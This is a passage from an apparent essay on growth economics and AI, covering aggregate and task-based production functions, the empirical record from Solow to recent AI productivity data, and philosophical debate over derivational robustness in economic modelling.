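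Sugden recommends this kind of check, in which theorists change a model to find out which assumptions its results depend on. Cartwright is less impressed, because she thinks that theorists usually vary their assumptions too little and that a handful of models is a risky basis for inferring that a result will hold in the real world. She sees more value in adding causes that are present in reality, as adding land does. Her objection, though serious, therefore counts more against some of the robot model's implications than against others.

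Real economies also have scaffolding. Cartwright praises Amartya Sen for studying how countries reduced poverty one at a time, instead of assuming that the same causes worked everywhere. In South Korea, exports created jobs that lifted people out of poverty, but Sen thought this depended on rapid investment, an educated workforce and a government that controlled the banks. The effect of robots may depend on similar arrangements. In the model, a fixed share of output becomes new robots. In a real country, the share would depend on who owned the robots, how the government taxed them, and what else the owners wanted to buy.

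## The empirical record of aggregate and task-based models

Economists have fitted production functions to real economies for almost a century, though never to one that runs on robots. These models describe past growth closely but explain it less well, and they have been of little help in forecasting growth decades ahead. A good fit is weaker evidence for a model than it looks, because economists have obtained equally good fits from artificial economies in which they knew the fitted function was false.

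### Solow's accounting for the United States

In *Technical Change and the Aggregate Production Function* (1957), Solow applied the TFP calculation to US nonfarm output per hour from 1909 to 1949 and counted the remainder as technical change. Felipe and McCombie note that others had calculated such remainders before, but that Solow was the first to tie them explicitly to a production function.

Between 1909 and 1949, output per hour rose from about 62 cents to $1.28 in 1939 prices, and Solow's index of technology rose by 81 percent. With the technology of 1909, an hour of work in 1949 would have produced about 70 cents ($1.28 divided by 1.81). Extra capital explained only about 8 of the 65 cents of growth, or one eighth, and technology explained the rest. Many economists had expected saving and investment to matter much more. Moses Abramovitz, who had found a similarly large remainder a year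 earlier, called it a "measure of our ignorance".

The remainder also depends heavily on how economists measure the inputs. In *The Explanation of Productivity Change* (1967), Dale Jorgenson and Zvi Griliches started with an estimate that growing inputs accounted for 52 percent of American output growth from 1945 to 1965. The figure rose to 97 percent after they adjusted for changes in the mix of workers and machines and in how intensively firms used them. They later scaled back the adjustments in response to criticism from Edward Denison, which restored a good part of the remainder.

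None of this tests the production function, since a remainder can be calculated to make the function match any path of output. Solow came closer to a test when he removed his estimate of technical change from output per hour, plotted the result against capital per hour, and fitted five curves, one of them a straight line. All five had correlations above 0.99, and he saw little reason to prefer any of them. He had left out the last seven years, whose points lay apart from the others. In 1958 Warren Hogan showed that an arithmetic mistake had caused the gap.

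### Kaldor's facts

In 1961 the Cambridge economist Nicholas Kaldor listed several regularities that he thought a theory of growth should explain. Output per worker and capital per worker grow at fairly steady rates. The return on capital, the ratio of capital to output, and the shares of income going to workers and owners show no lasting trend. Growth rates differ widely between countries.

Solow's growth model reproduces the steady ratios if technology acts like extra workers. Suppose an economy invests 20 percent of its output, its machines wear out at 5 percent a year, and output grows at 3 percent a year. Capital grows faster than output when it is worth less than 2.5 years of output, and more slowly when it is worth more. The ratio of capital to annual output therefore settles at 2.5.

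Fitting these facts is an achievement for so small a model, but economists knew roughly what the facts were when they chose its assumptions. The facts also fit rival theories. Kaldor rejected the aggregate production function and explained the same regularities without it. Among theories that do use a production function, steady income shares are compatible with both a Cobb-Douglas form and a σ below 1 combined with technology that augments only labor.

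One of Kaldor's regularities, the stability of labor's share of income, has also weakened. In the figures Jones and Tonetti use for American private business, capital's share of income was 35 percent in 1950, 33 percent in 1975 and 2000, and 42 percent in 2023. So labor's share held at about two thirds for half a century and then fell by nine points in 23 years, a change that could not have been predicted from Kaldor's list.

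### Rich and poor countries

Comparing countries gives a harder test, because investment and population growth differ far more between countries than they do over time in the United States. In the long run of Solow's model with a Cobb-Douglas function, output per worker is proportional to

(s/(n + g + δ))^(α/(1−α))

where s is the share of output invested, n is the growth of the workforce, g is the growth of technology and δ is the rate at which capital wears out. If capital's exponent α is one third, the outer exponent is one half. A country that invests four times as large a share of its output as another should then be twice as rich.

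Gregory Mankiw, David Romer and David Weil tested the Solow model on 98 countries in *A Contribution to the Empirics of Economic Growth* (1992). Investment and population growth accounted for 59 percent of the variation in income per working-age person in 1985, and both had effects in the predicted direction. But the effects were much larger than predicted. In the fitted equation, a country that invested four times as large a share of its output as another was almost eight times as rich, which would require capital's share of income, α, to be about 0.6 instead of one third.

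To fix this, they added education as a second kind of capital, measured by the share of working-age people in secondary school. The model then accounted for 78 percent of the variation, and the exponents on physical capital and education both came out near 0.3. It did much worse among the 22 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, where the original model accounted for about 1 percent of the variation and the extended one for 24 percent.

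Peter Klenow and Andrés Rodríguez-Clare reopened the question in *The Neoclassical Revival in Growth Economics* (1997). Measuring education by secondary enrollment alone had exaggerated the differences between countries, because secondary enrollment varies much more than primary enrollment. With broader measures of schooling, productivity (the part that capital and education leave unexplained) accounted for half or more of the differences in income and about nine tenths of the differences in growth rates. The model had fit the data well, at 78 percent, but much of what it attributed to education seems to have been due to technology or institutions. The correction changed the size of the model's estimated effects more than their direction.

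### Capital without workers in the Soviet Union

The Soviet Union comes closest to a historical test of what happens when the stock of machines grows much faster than the workforce. Its planners invested heavily for decades, but growth slowed steadily after the fast 1950s. Martin Weitzman, in *Soviet Postwar Economic Growth and Capital-Labor Substitution* (1970), fitted a CES function to Soviet industry and found a σ of about 0.4. On that reading, each additional machine added less output than the one before because labor had become the scarce input.

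A Cobb-Douglas function can fit the same slowdown if technical progress faded, so the data do not establish that σ was low. The case still counts in favor of the simple models. They predict diminishing returns to capital that cannot replace workers, and a country that accumulated such capital on a huge scale did experience them.

Many experts had failed to predict this. In the 1961 edition of his textbook, Samuelson suggested that Soviet output might overtake American output as early as 1984. In the 1980 edition, he moved the earliest date to 2002.

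### Forecasts over several decades

That mistake was not unusual. William Easterly, Michael Kremer, Lant Pritchett and Lawrence Summers showed one reason in *Good Policy or Good Luck?* (1993). A country's growth in one decade had a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.3 with its growth in the next. The national characteristics that economists use to explain growth, such as education, were far more persistent, with correlations of 0.6 to 0.9. Because these characteristics change so little, they cannot explain much of the change in a country's growth from one decade to the next.

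In *An Econometric Model of International Growth Dynamics for Long-Horizon Forecasting* (2022), Ulrich Müller, James Stock and Mark Watson fitted a statistical model to income per person in 113 countries from 1900 to 2017 and used it to project incomes a century ahead. The model allows countries to share a common trend and to catch up with it at different speeds. Pooling the countries gave a narrower range of likely outcomes than studying each alone, but the range was still very wide, even though the method assumes that the future follows the same general pattern as the past.

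Experts are also uncertain about long-run growth. *Uncertainty in Forecasts of Long-Run Economic Growth* (Peter Christensen, Kenneth Gillingham and William Nordhaus, 2018) reports a survey of economists on growth in world output per person from 2010 to 2100. The combined median was 2.1 percent a year, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. One standard deviation either side of the median is 1.0 or 3.2 percent a year. After 90 years, output per person would be about seven times as high at the higher rate as at the lower one.

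A production function does little to narrow the uncertainty in long-run income forecasts. In Solow's accounting, most growth in output per worker comes from technology, but his model takes the growth of technology as given. Anyone who uses it to forecast income in 2100 still has to guess how fast technology will grow, and the forecast depends mostly on that guess.

### Good predictions from a false function

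Fisher's simulations bear most directly on how to interpret a good fit, because a false Cobb-Douglas function worked well in them while labor's share was steady. In *Aggregate Production Functions and the Explanation of Wages* (1971), he simulated small economies in which every firm made the same product and hired the same kind of labor, but each had its own Cobb-Douglas function and its own capital, which no other firm could use. The firms' functions differed in ways that violate the aggregation conditions. Workers moved between firms until their marginal product was the same everywhere.

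Fisher added up output and labor, built an index of total capital, and fitted one Cobb-Douglas function to the totals. He then compared the wage this function implied with the wage that workers in the simulation earned.

The predicted and actual wages agreed well while labor's share of income was steady because a Cobb-Douglas function sets the wage equal to labor's fixed exponent times output per worker. Suppose the exponent is 0.7 and output per worker rises from 100 to 150. The predicted wage then rises from 70 to 105. This is correct if labor still receives 70 percent of income, regardless of how individual firms produce their output. If labor's share has fallen to 50 percent, the actual wage is 75 and the prediction is 40 percent too high.

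Fisher, Solow and Kearl extended the experiments in *Aggregate Production Functions: Some CES Experiments* (1977), giving the firms CES functions and fitting an aggregate CES function. Their verdict that such functions were too useful to pass up came out of this work, which had shown them that a function without theoretical justification could still give useful answers.

The simulations support the defense because they show that economists can use the function to study how wages move in a country with stable income shares without first proving that its capital can be added together. But the function would have fitted about as well had it been false, so its good fit, the most common reason for believing in it, is not evidence that it is true.

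Critics also argue that the fit may not reflect production at all. Total income equals wages plus profits by definition, and when income shares are stable, this accounting identity can have almost exactly the form of a Cobb-Douglas function, whatever the technology. Felipe and McCombie list this among three criticisms that they believe economists forgot without answering, and they report that Solow rejected this one.

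### Automation and American wages

Task models have a shorter record, but they can explain a fall in wages that simpler models cannot. Between 1980 and the 2010s, the real wages of American men without a high school diploma fell by roughly 15 percent. If new technology only makes educated workers more productive, and the two kinds of worker complement each other, the wages of less educated workers should rise too. In a task model their wages can fall, because machines can take over the tasks they do best and leave them competing for the rest.

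Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo applied this explanation in *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality* (2022). They divided workers into 500 groups by education, age, sex, ethnicity and place of birth. For each group they estimated *task displacement*, the share of its work automated since 1980. Displacement was high if many of the group's members had done routine jobs in industries where automation had cut labor's share of income. For instance, men without degrees who worked in car plants lost many tasks, while women with postgraduate degrees lost few.

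Groups that lost more tasks had much worse wage growth. Displacement accounted for 50 to 70 percent of the changes in the American wage structure over the period. The relationship held when Acemoglu and Restrepo allowed for declining unions, growing market power and investment in equipment that does not automate work.

They also showed how automation can change wages a great deal while adding little to productivity. Suppose a machine does for 90 cents what a worker did for a dollar, and the task makes up 2 percent of an industry's costs. The industry's costs fall by only 0.2 percent, even though workers lose the whole task.

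This is strong evidence that the mechanism in task models is real, but weaker evidence about the size of its effect, because the labor share depends partly on wages and Acemoglu and Restrepo had to infer how much of each industry's decline was due to automation. Comparing groups also shows only how their wages changed relative to one another, so the effect on the average wage has to come from the rest of the model. Finally, the result concerns routine work from 1980 to 2016, so applying it to AI requires first deciding which tasks AI will take.

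### How much growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti use the same kind of model to estimate how much of American productivity growth since 1950 came from automating tasks. By one definition, they find that none of it did, because a firm automates a task when a machine becomes as cheap as a worker, and so saves nothing at the moment of the switch. The gain comes later, because machines keep improving faster than people do. If machines' productivity at a task grows 3.6 percent a year relative to workers', it doubles relative to workers' in the 20 years after the switch.

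This gives a simple formula for TFP growth:

TFP growth = baseline growth + capital's share of income × the machines' lead

The baseline covers workers getting better at their tasks and anything else that raises all production equally. The lead is how much faster productivity grows on machines' tasks than on workers' tasks.

In the national accounts, TFP in private business grew by 1.2 percent a year from 1950 to 2023, and capital's share averaged 35 percent. Jones and Tonetti separate the baseline from the lead using the labor-augmenting term, which grew by 2.3 percent a year. Part of that growth came from concentrating workers on fewer tasks. If machines take over a fraction x of the remaining human tasks each year, this concentration adds at least x/(1 − σ) to the term's annual growth, provided that the tasks firms automate use at least as much labor as the average remaining task. Jones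 and Tonetti defend that condition with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people tend to be easy for machines.

With x at 1.7 percent and σ at 0.3, concentration adds 2.4 points. The baseline is then at most −0.1 percent, so almost all productivity growth must have come from the machines' lead, which is at least 3.6 points.

Jones and Tonetti then imagine that firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 while machines kept improving at the old ones. Those tasks would have become so cheap that capital's share of income in 2023 would have been close to zero instead of 42 percent. Because improvements in machines would then have applied to almost none of total costs, TFP growth would have been 1.0 percentage point a year lower, a loss of 87 percent. If firms had instead stopped automating new tasks in 1987, the loss would have been 57 percent in motor vehicles,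 50 percent in retail and in software, and 20 percent in computers. Jones and Tonetti assume that inventors would have kept improving machines at the same pace even though nobody could use them for new tasks, but they accept that research would probably have shifted.

### An automation rate from ChatGPT

Nobody publishes statistics on the share of tasks that machines perform, so Jones and Tonetti used OpenAI's Deep Research tool to estimate it. For each sector, the tool listed 100 or more essential tasks that already existed in 1950 and that people could in principle do. It then estimated how far each task was automated, decade by decade. The estimated average for private business rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023.

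This estimate depends on how finely the list divides the work, since splitting one automated task into three raises the average. A language model may also give a smooth and plausible history whether or not the evidence supports one. The motor vehicle prompt includes an instruction to consider the fraction of *farms* that had automated each task, apparently left over from the agriculture version. Jones and Tonetti plan to refine the prompts and repeat the exercise many times to see how much the answers vary.

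The results for private business depend a great deal on this number, and on σ:

| | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.3, automation rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline growth, at most | 0.4% | −0.1% | −0.9% | 1.1% |
| Machines' lead, at least | 2.2 points | 3.6 points | 6.2 points | 0.1 points |
| TFP growth lost by freezing automation, at least | 57% | 87% | 134% | not given |

A loss above 100 percent means that productivity would have fallen. If the true automation rate was half of what ChatGPT reported, concentration adds only 1.2 points, the baseline rises to 1.1 percent, and almost nothing is left to attribute to the machines' lead. By the same formula, the minimum loss from the freeze would then be only a few percent of TFP growth. The lead is also a minimum estimate, so the true lead could still be large, but the accounts would no longer show this.

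The headline result has changed as the inputs have changed. In their January 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti wrote that a freeze would have eliminated essentially all TFP growth, and warned that the ChatGPT measure was the key "weak link" in their results. Balsinde's summary of a talk they gave that February, *Past Automation and Future AI*, puts automation's contribution at around half. The 87 percent figure comes from the March draft. By July, Bayesian Investor's blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) described a version with a σ of 0.2, which would lower the minimum lead to about 2.8 points if nothing else changed. Jones and Tonetti released another version in November.

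The exercise shows only that if tasks are strong complements and machines took over close to 2 percent of the remaining human work each year, then the spread of automation to new tasks accounted for most of postwar productivity growth. No one has yet measured that yearly rate well enough to confirm the second condition.

The longer history of computing also provides evidence for the first condition. A modern chip has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s. If computing power substituted easily for other inputs, its owners should be collecting a growing share of national income. Jones and Tonetti find that computers' share of income in private business rose from 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent. The decline is consistent with weak links, which would cause computing's share of income to fall as it becomes cheaper and more plentiful.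 The rise in the 1990s fits too if firms were quickly giving computers new tasks at the time. But because the model can account for either a rise or a fall, its fit with these data is only weak evidence for it.

### AI in the data to late 2026

The first broad evidence on AI comes from *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a staff paper by four Federal Reserve economists (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026). It was published in November but is based mostly on analysis from June. The economists judge that AI's effects on aggregate productivity have been small so far. American productivity growth has picked up, but they think the causes mostly predate generative AI. They find small and mixed effects on the labor market. They still consider large and lasting productivity gains likely.

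So far AI appears in the national accounts mainly as capital. 金融界's *美联储论文揭示AI繁荣背后现实落差* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the staff paper, reports that companies announced more than $1 trillion of data center projects in 2025, up from almost $300 billion in 2024. About half of the spending goes to imports, which add nothing to American output. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) ran the buildout through the Federal Reserve's model of the economy and found that it had raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent, or 0.6 percent with the rise in share prices included. The estimate counts only the effects of spending, not any productivity gains, which Furman, a former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, calls debatable and not large.

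Economists read the productivity figures differently. Output per hour grew at an annual rate of 1.8 percent in the last quarter of 2025. Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution*, prefers a San Francisco Fed measure that removes the effect of using workers and machines more intensively, and it shows growth of only 0.2 percent over the year. Imas (2026), in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, at first saw no gains in the aggregate data but changed his mind in March after a large upward revision. Revisions this large make a small effect of AI very hard to detect.

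Low use could explain a small effect. By early 2026, more than 40 percent of American workers used AI at work, but only about 10 percent used it daily, according to surveys in the staff paper, as cited by 金融界. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed executives and also found that adoption was wide but shallow, with measured gains smaller than executives perceived. Solow remarked in 1987 that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." About a decade later, American output per hour was growing roughly 3 percent a year, and then the surge faded.

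The clearest sign of AI's effect on the labor market is among young workers. One study in the staff paper found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16 percent relative to other workers, mostly because firms hired fewer of them. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen put the gap at 19 percent in August 2026. As with the earlier automation of routine work, particular groups seem to have been displaced with little change in the totals. Of the two kinds of model, only task models can represent this pattern.

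Task models have also produced forecasts that can be checked over the coming years. Jones and Tonetti cite a 2024 estimate by Acemoglu that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth over a decade, and a reply by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who questioned some of his empirical choices and arrived at 0.7 points. 冯 (2026) reports in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* that in July 2026 Furman guessed AI had added about half a percentage point to labor productivity in total since 2019. Spread over the three and a half years since ChatGPT appeared, that is about 0.14 points a year, nearer to the lower forecast. But it is one economist's rough judgment about a period when few firms used AI intensively. If the higher forecast is right, TFP will be only 2 percent above its previous path after three years, but about 7 percent above it after ten, a gap that should be visible in the national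 accounts.

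## Derivational robustness

Economists will have to wait years to compare most forecasts about transformative AI with events. In the meantime, they can replace a model's doubtful assumptions and check whether its result still holds. If it does, the result has *derivational robustness*, a term from the philosopher James Woodward. Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni argue in *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis* (2010) that much of theoretical economics consists of this kind of check.

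Derivational robustness is easy to confuse with two other checks. Scientists test *measurement robustness* by measuring the same thing in several independent ways. Very different experiments gave the same value for Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance, which helped convince physicists that molecules exist. Those experiments involved real matter, whereas a derivation involves only equations. In a *sensitivity analysis*, modelers keep the equations and change the numbers in them. For example, a modeler could make households on Schelling's checkerboard want half of their neighbors to be similar to them, instead of a third. Changing the rule for where discontented households move, which Houkes, Seselja and Vaesen give as an example of social scientists' practice, alters an assumption rather than a number.

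### Levins's independent lies

The idea comes from population biology. Richard Levins wanted to study species that evolve while their numbers and surroundings also change. *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (Levins 1966) points out that a faithful model might need 100 simultaneous equations and hundreds of measurements, some of which would take a lifetime each. He preferred simple models that gave up precision. To find out whether a result came from their artificial details, he studied the same problem with several models that shared a biological assumption but simplified everything else differently. He wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies", and called a result that followed from all the models a *robust theorem*.

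One of Levins's robust theorems is that species in an unpredictable environment evolve to cope with a wide range of conditions. He derived it from a model with a few distinct environments, a model with a continuous range of them, and a model that included genes, which the other two left out.

He also described a theorem that was not robust, according to which species that multiply quickly have smaller average populations. It followed from a standard equation for population growth:

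dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K

Here x is the population, r is how fast it can multiply, and K is the largest population the environment can support. The biologist Egbert Leigh derived the same result from a different model, with many predators and prey and no K. But Levins found that the two models agreed only because they shared a flaw. In both, a high r also made an overgrown population crash faster, which nobody had intended r to represent. He added that the result can reverse if outside predators take a constant fraction of the population each year. If K is 1,000 and predators take a tenth each year, the population settles at 500 when r is 0.2 and at 800 when r is 0.5.

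### Agreement among false models

*A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building* (Orzack and Sober 1993) distinguishes three situations. If we know that one of several models is true, and they all imply a result, then the result is true. If we know that they are all false, or don't know whether any is true, their agreement proves nothing, because it may reflect only something the models have in common. Every economic model is false in some respect, so on this view economists seem to have nothing to learn from agreement among their models.

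Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, objects that models are usually partly true and partly false. He divides each model into a core, C, that all the models share and a part, V, that varies. If C implies a result R when combined with each of V₁, V₂ and so on, and the Vs cover every possibility, then C alone implies R. In practice the Vs never cover every possibility, but the more of the plausible ones they cover, the more confident we can be that R depends on C. We still need observation, first to choose a believable core and later to test what follows from it. This answers Orzack and Sober's logical point, but it also means that R is no more believable than C.

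The philosopher William Wimsatt explained in 1981 why independence matters. Several independent lines of reasoning that reach the same conclusion are together stronger than the best of them, while a long chain of reasoning is weaker than its weakest link. Suppose a claim starts with even odds, and three independent methods each give the right answer 70 percent of the time. If all three support the claim, its probability rises to 93 percent. If the methods always make the same mistakes, they count as one method, and the probability rises only to 70 percent. Wimsatt thought evolutionary biology had a similar problem. Many models implied that natural selection cannot act on whole groups, but he attributed this result to a simplification that all the models shared.

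Michael Weisberg turned Levins's suggestion into a procedure in *Robustness Analysis* (2006). As Kuorikoski and colleagues summarize it, modelers look for a result that several models imply, then for a structure that those models share. They then state a robust theorem of the form "other things being equal, if C, then R", and finally check how far it holds when the numbers change.

The usual example is a model of predators and prey by Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra:

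dx/dt = αx − βxy

dy/dt = δxy − γy

In the Lotka-Volterra model, prey grow at rate α without predators, and predators die off at rate γ without prey. β and δ measure how much encounters between them reduce the prey and add to the predators. The populations balance when there are γ/δ prey and α/β predators. If α is 0.5, β is 0.01, γ is 0.3 and δ is 0.001, that means 300 prey and 50 predators. A poison that kills a tenth of both species each year lowers α to 0.4 and raises γ to 0.4, which moves the balance to 400 prey and 40 predators. Later modelers found the same effect when they let prey hide, and again in simulations that follow individual animals. These models share the assumption that predators reduce the growth of prey while prey increase the growth of predators. The robust theorem concerns only the direction of the change, so the other models need not give exactly 400 prey.

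### The argument for economics

Kuorikoski and colleagues divide a model's assumptions into three kinds. *Substantial* assumptions describe the mechanism that the economist is studying. *Galilean* assumptions remove other causes that might interfere with it, as a growth model does when it leaves out land. *Tractability* assumptions are there only to make the mathematics solvable, much like Musgrave's heuristic assumptions. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

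1. An economic model combines a core that economists have some reason to believe with false assumptions that make it solvable.
2. Economists usually can't tell in advance whether one of these false assumptions is responsible for the result. Physicists can sometimes calculate the error that a simplification causes, but economists have no fundamental theory that would let them do so.
3. If the result still follows when they replace a false assumption with a different one, the original assumption was not necessary.
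4. The replacement may be false too, but economists should have no reason to expect it to cause the same error.
5. Each successful replacement therefore makes it more likely that the result comes from the core.
6. Because economists trust the core more than the other assumptions, they should become more confident in the result.

Their main example is Paul Krugman's 1991 model of why industry concentrates in some regions. Krugman assumed "iceberg" transport costs, meaning that a fraction of every shipment melts away on the journey, so that he didn't have to model a transport industry. He found that factories cluster when large-scale production is much cheaper, firms have market power and transport costs are low. In 2002 Gianmarco Ottaviano and colleagues found that the main results still held when they made transport costs proportional to distance and changed the formula for what consumers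 want.

A simpler example shows why. A firm has a factory in one city and also sells 40,000 units a year in another. Each unit costs $5 to make. A second factory would save all the shipping but cost an extra $50,000 a year to keep open. If shipping costs a fixed amount per unit, the firm keeps a single factory as long as that amount is below $1.25. With iceberg costs, it keeps a single factory as long as less than a fifth of each shipment melts, since at one fifth it would have to make 10,000 extra units, which would cost $50,000. Either way, cheap shipping concentrates production. The form of the shipping cost doesn't matter because the firm only compares the total with $50,000.

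Relaxing a Galilean assumption has a different purpose. When economists added a cost of transporting farm goods to Krugman's model, factories could spread out again even when manufactured goods were cheap to ship. Kuorikoski and colleagues think this result revealed another cause that matters. They don't consider it a failure of the original theorem, which applies when other things are equal. Their view is reasonable if the question is what one mechanism tends to do, but it is little help to someone who wants to know where factories will be in 20 years.

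### Two objections and a reply

Odenbaugh and Alexandrova (2011), in *Buyer beware*, reply that robustness analysis can discover hypotheses but not confirm them. They argue that modelers replace some false assumptions but never all of them, so the result could still depend on those that remain. They add that the variants are rarely independent, since modelers take them from the same standard toolbox and often choose them because they preserve the result.

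One of their examples is a theorem that different kinds of auction bring in the same revenue on average. Suppose two bidders each value a painting at between $0 and $100, with every value equally likely. If the winner pays the loser's bid, both should bid their full value, and the seller gets $33 on average. If the winner pays their own bid, both should bid half their value, and the seller again gets $33 on average. The theorem holds for many auction rules, but it fails when the bidders' information is related, as when two oil companies estimate the size of the same field.

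Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2012), in *Robustness analysis disclaimer*, answer that this example supports them. Economists varied the model and found that the theorem depends on independent information, so they know not to trust it where information is related. Nobody has replaced some of the other assumptions, but every model contains false ones. If a single false assumption disqualified a model, a physicist's model with a slightly inaccurate gravitational constant would not represent gravity. Confidence comes in degrees, and changing one assumption out of many adds little to it.

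Their reply about independence is less convincing. They point out that iceberg and proportional transport costs share a true assumption, that transport is costly, and distort it in different ways. That argument works for transport costs, but they also concede that a couple of variants from a standard toolbox provide no genuinely independent evidence, and that no amount of variation helps if a field never questions its core assumptions. To guard against a biased choice of variants, they rely on economists' liking for showing that their rivals' results are fragile. They admit that they don't know whether economists publish more successes than failures, and only bet that economists don't.

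### Work since 2020

Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, argues that models cannot have the kind of probabilistic independence that the 2010 argument needs. Both derivations use the same core, so success with one set of assumptions makes success with the other more likely. This is a good reason not to treat three models as three independent measurements and claim 93 percent confidence. But it does not affect the simpler point that the assumption of melting icebergs can't be necessary for a result that also follows without it.

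Orzack and Sober, writing with the philosopher Brian McLoone, raised a different problem in 2025. When a model implies a result, the fact that it does so is a logical truth. Logical truths always have a probability of one in standard probability theory, so learning one can't change how probable anything else is. Lehtinen, one of the economists' defenders, replies in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness* that this applies only to people who already know everything that follows from their assumptions, which modelers do not. He proposes that deriving a result from a new set of assumptions that includes X should raise our confidence that X matters for the result, while deriving it without X should lower that confidence. He adds that confidence hardly changes if everyone already expected the replaced assumptions to be irrelevant.

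Lehtinen accepts that derivational robustness is not empirical confirmation, but he thinks it can help extend empirical support from one result to another. If data support one result of a model, and another result depends on the same assumptions, the data indirectly support the second result too. The evidence on automation and American wages could therefore support what task models imply about AI. It would support claims about partial automation much better than claims about an economy without workers, which also depend on machines learning every task, something the wage data did not test.

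Casini and Landes (2022), in *Confirmation by Robustness Analysis*, use probability theory to show that varying assumptions can confirm a hypothesis, but that repeating a test with the same assumptions sometimes confirms it more. This can happen when the varied assumptions are not independent of one another, so how models differ matters more than how many agree. They contrast the financial models that central banks use with two unorthodox ones. The central banks' models differ in many details, but they all assume rational expectations and have trouble explaining bubbles and crashes. The two unorthodox models have little in common except that their traders differ from one another. One treats the market like a fluid that changes state, and the other treats trading strategies like evolving organisms. Both reproduce patterns in real prices that the standard models struggle with, such as large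 movements following one another.

### Four questions to ask

The debate suggests four questions to ask when someone calls a result robust:

1. What did the modelers vary?
2. What do all the variants share?
3. Is the shared part plausible?
4. Did the modelers choose the variants fairly?

The two versions of the factory example differ only in the form of the shipping cost. Both assume that keeping a second factory open costs $50,000, and the result depends on this assumption. If that cost were zero, the firm would produce in both cities however cheap shipping became. The assumption is plausible because firms must pay rent and managers even when a factory produces little.

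The choice of variants was less fair, since a fair set includes those a critic would expect to break the result, and neither version allows for crowding. Suppose that producing everything in one city raises the firm's rent and wage costs by $30,000 a year. The firm will then keep a single factory only if shipping costs less than 50 cents per unit, instead of $1.25. If crowding costs more than $50,000 a year, the firm will open a second factory even if shipping is free. Trying more formulas for shipping costs would not have revealed this.

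### What AI growth models share

Growth models of AI differ in their production functions, in how they treat research, and in how quickly machines take over tasks. Nearly all share the first three assumptions in this table, and many share the fourth.

| Shared assumption | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| Homogeneous capital | Machines that are useless outside one job |
| Competitive markets | AI companies that charge far more than their costs, and employers that can hold wages down |
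| Stable demand for output | Goods that nobody buys and savings that nobody invests |
| Full employment | Displaced workers who don't find other jobs |

Comparing a Cobb-Douglas function with a CES function does not test these assumptions if both models contain them. How much they matter depends on the result in question and can sometimes be calculated.

In the earlier task model, with three units of capital, one unit of labor and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, output rose from 3 to 4 when the automated share of tasks rose from 50 to 75 percent. This result assumes that the half of the workforce that lost its tasks moved straight into the remaining ones. If those people stayed unemployed, output would rise only to 3.2, so four fifths of the gain from automation depended on their finding new work. Full employment may be a reasonable assumption over several decades, but it is doubtful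 for the first years of rapid automation. The assumption is not universal, since Korinek, Jones and colleagues include unemployment in their scenarios to 2030.

Demand could matter as much. Suppose workers spend 95 percent of their income and owners of capital spend half of theirs. If labor's share of income falls from 60 to 30 percent, consumption falls from 77 to about 64 percent of output. Investment then has to rise from 23 to about 36 percent of output, or some of what the economy can produce will go unsold. In most growth models investment rises automatically, because all savings become new capital. In a real economy, companies would have to want that much more capital while consumers were buying a smaller share of output. They might if capital were profitable enough, but most growth models assume they would, so those models can't provide evidence for it.

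The assumption that capital is homogeneous is most likely to mislead about speed, because a model in which any machine can do any automated task leaves out the years that firms would spend replacing specialized equipment. The assumption of competition matters most for predictions about who gains.

The bet that rivals would look for weaknesses has proved partly right, since critics have already objected that the models neglect demand and the need to oversee machines. To complete the test, someone still has to add scarce oversight or weak demand to a growth model and see which results change.

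## How AI results change with the form of the production function

Few economists have added weak demand or scarce oversight to a growth model, but many have changed the production function. Some results keep their direction under a different function, while others go from a gain of 14 percent to an infinite one. The easiest way to tell which results are which is to apply the same shock to several functions and compare the outcomes.

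### Infinite productivity at some tasks

Suppose some tasks become infinitely productive and nothing else changes. Jones and Tonetti calculate the effect in their task model, where Y^ρ is a sum with a term for every task. In a competitive economy, each group of tasks makes up a fraction of that sum equal to its share of income. When σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is below 1, ρ is negative, so a task's term shrinks to zero as its quantity grows without limit. If the improved tasks receive a share s of income, 1 − s of the sum is left, and

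new output ÷ old output = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Jones and Tonetti apply this to all work that could be done remotely on a computer, which they assume earns half of labor income, or one third of all income. They also apply it to software, about 2 percent of GDP. The table adds a milder shock, in which the output of the cognitive tasks rises tenfold. Its entries give total output as a multiple of its old level.

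| σ between tasks | Cognitive work, infinite | Cognitive work, tenfold | Software, infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.14 | 1.14 | 1.007 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.43 | 1.02 |
| 0.75 | 3.4 | 1.80 | 1.06 |
| 1 | Infinite | 2.15 | Infinite |
| 2 | Infinite | 2.96 | Infinite |

At Jones and Tonetti's preferred σ of 0.3, infinitely productive cognitive work would raise output by only about 19 percent (they give 18), because nursing, plumbing and the other remaining tasks would limit production. If σ is 1, infinite productivity in software alone would make output infinite. They take this as a sign that σ is below 1, which seems right, because computers have already made arithmetic almost free without making output infinite.

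The functions disagree much less about a tenfold improvement, where the highest result is 2.6 times the lowest. Setting productivity to infinity is a good way to find the ceiling on output when tasks are complements, but it makes the choice of function look more important than it would be for most real improvements.

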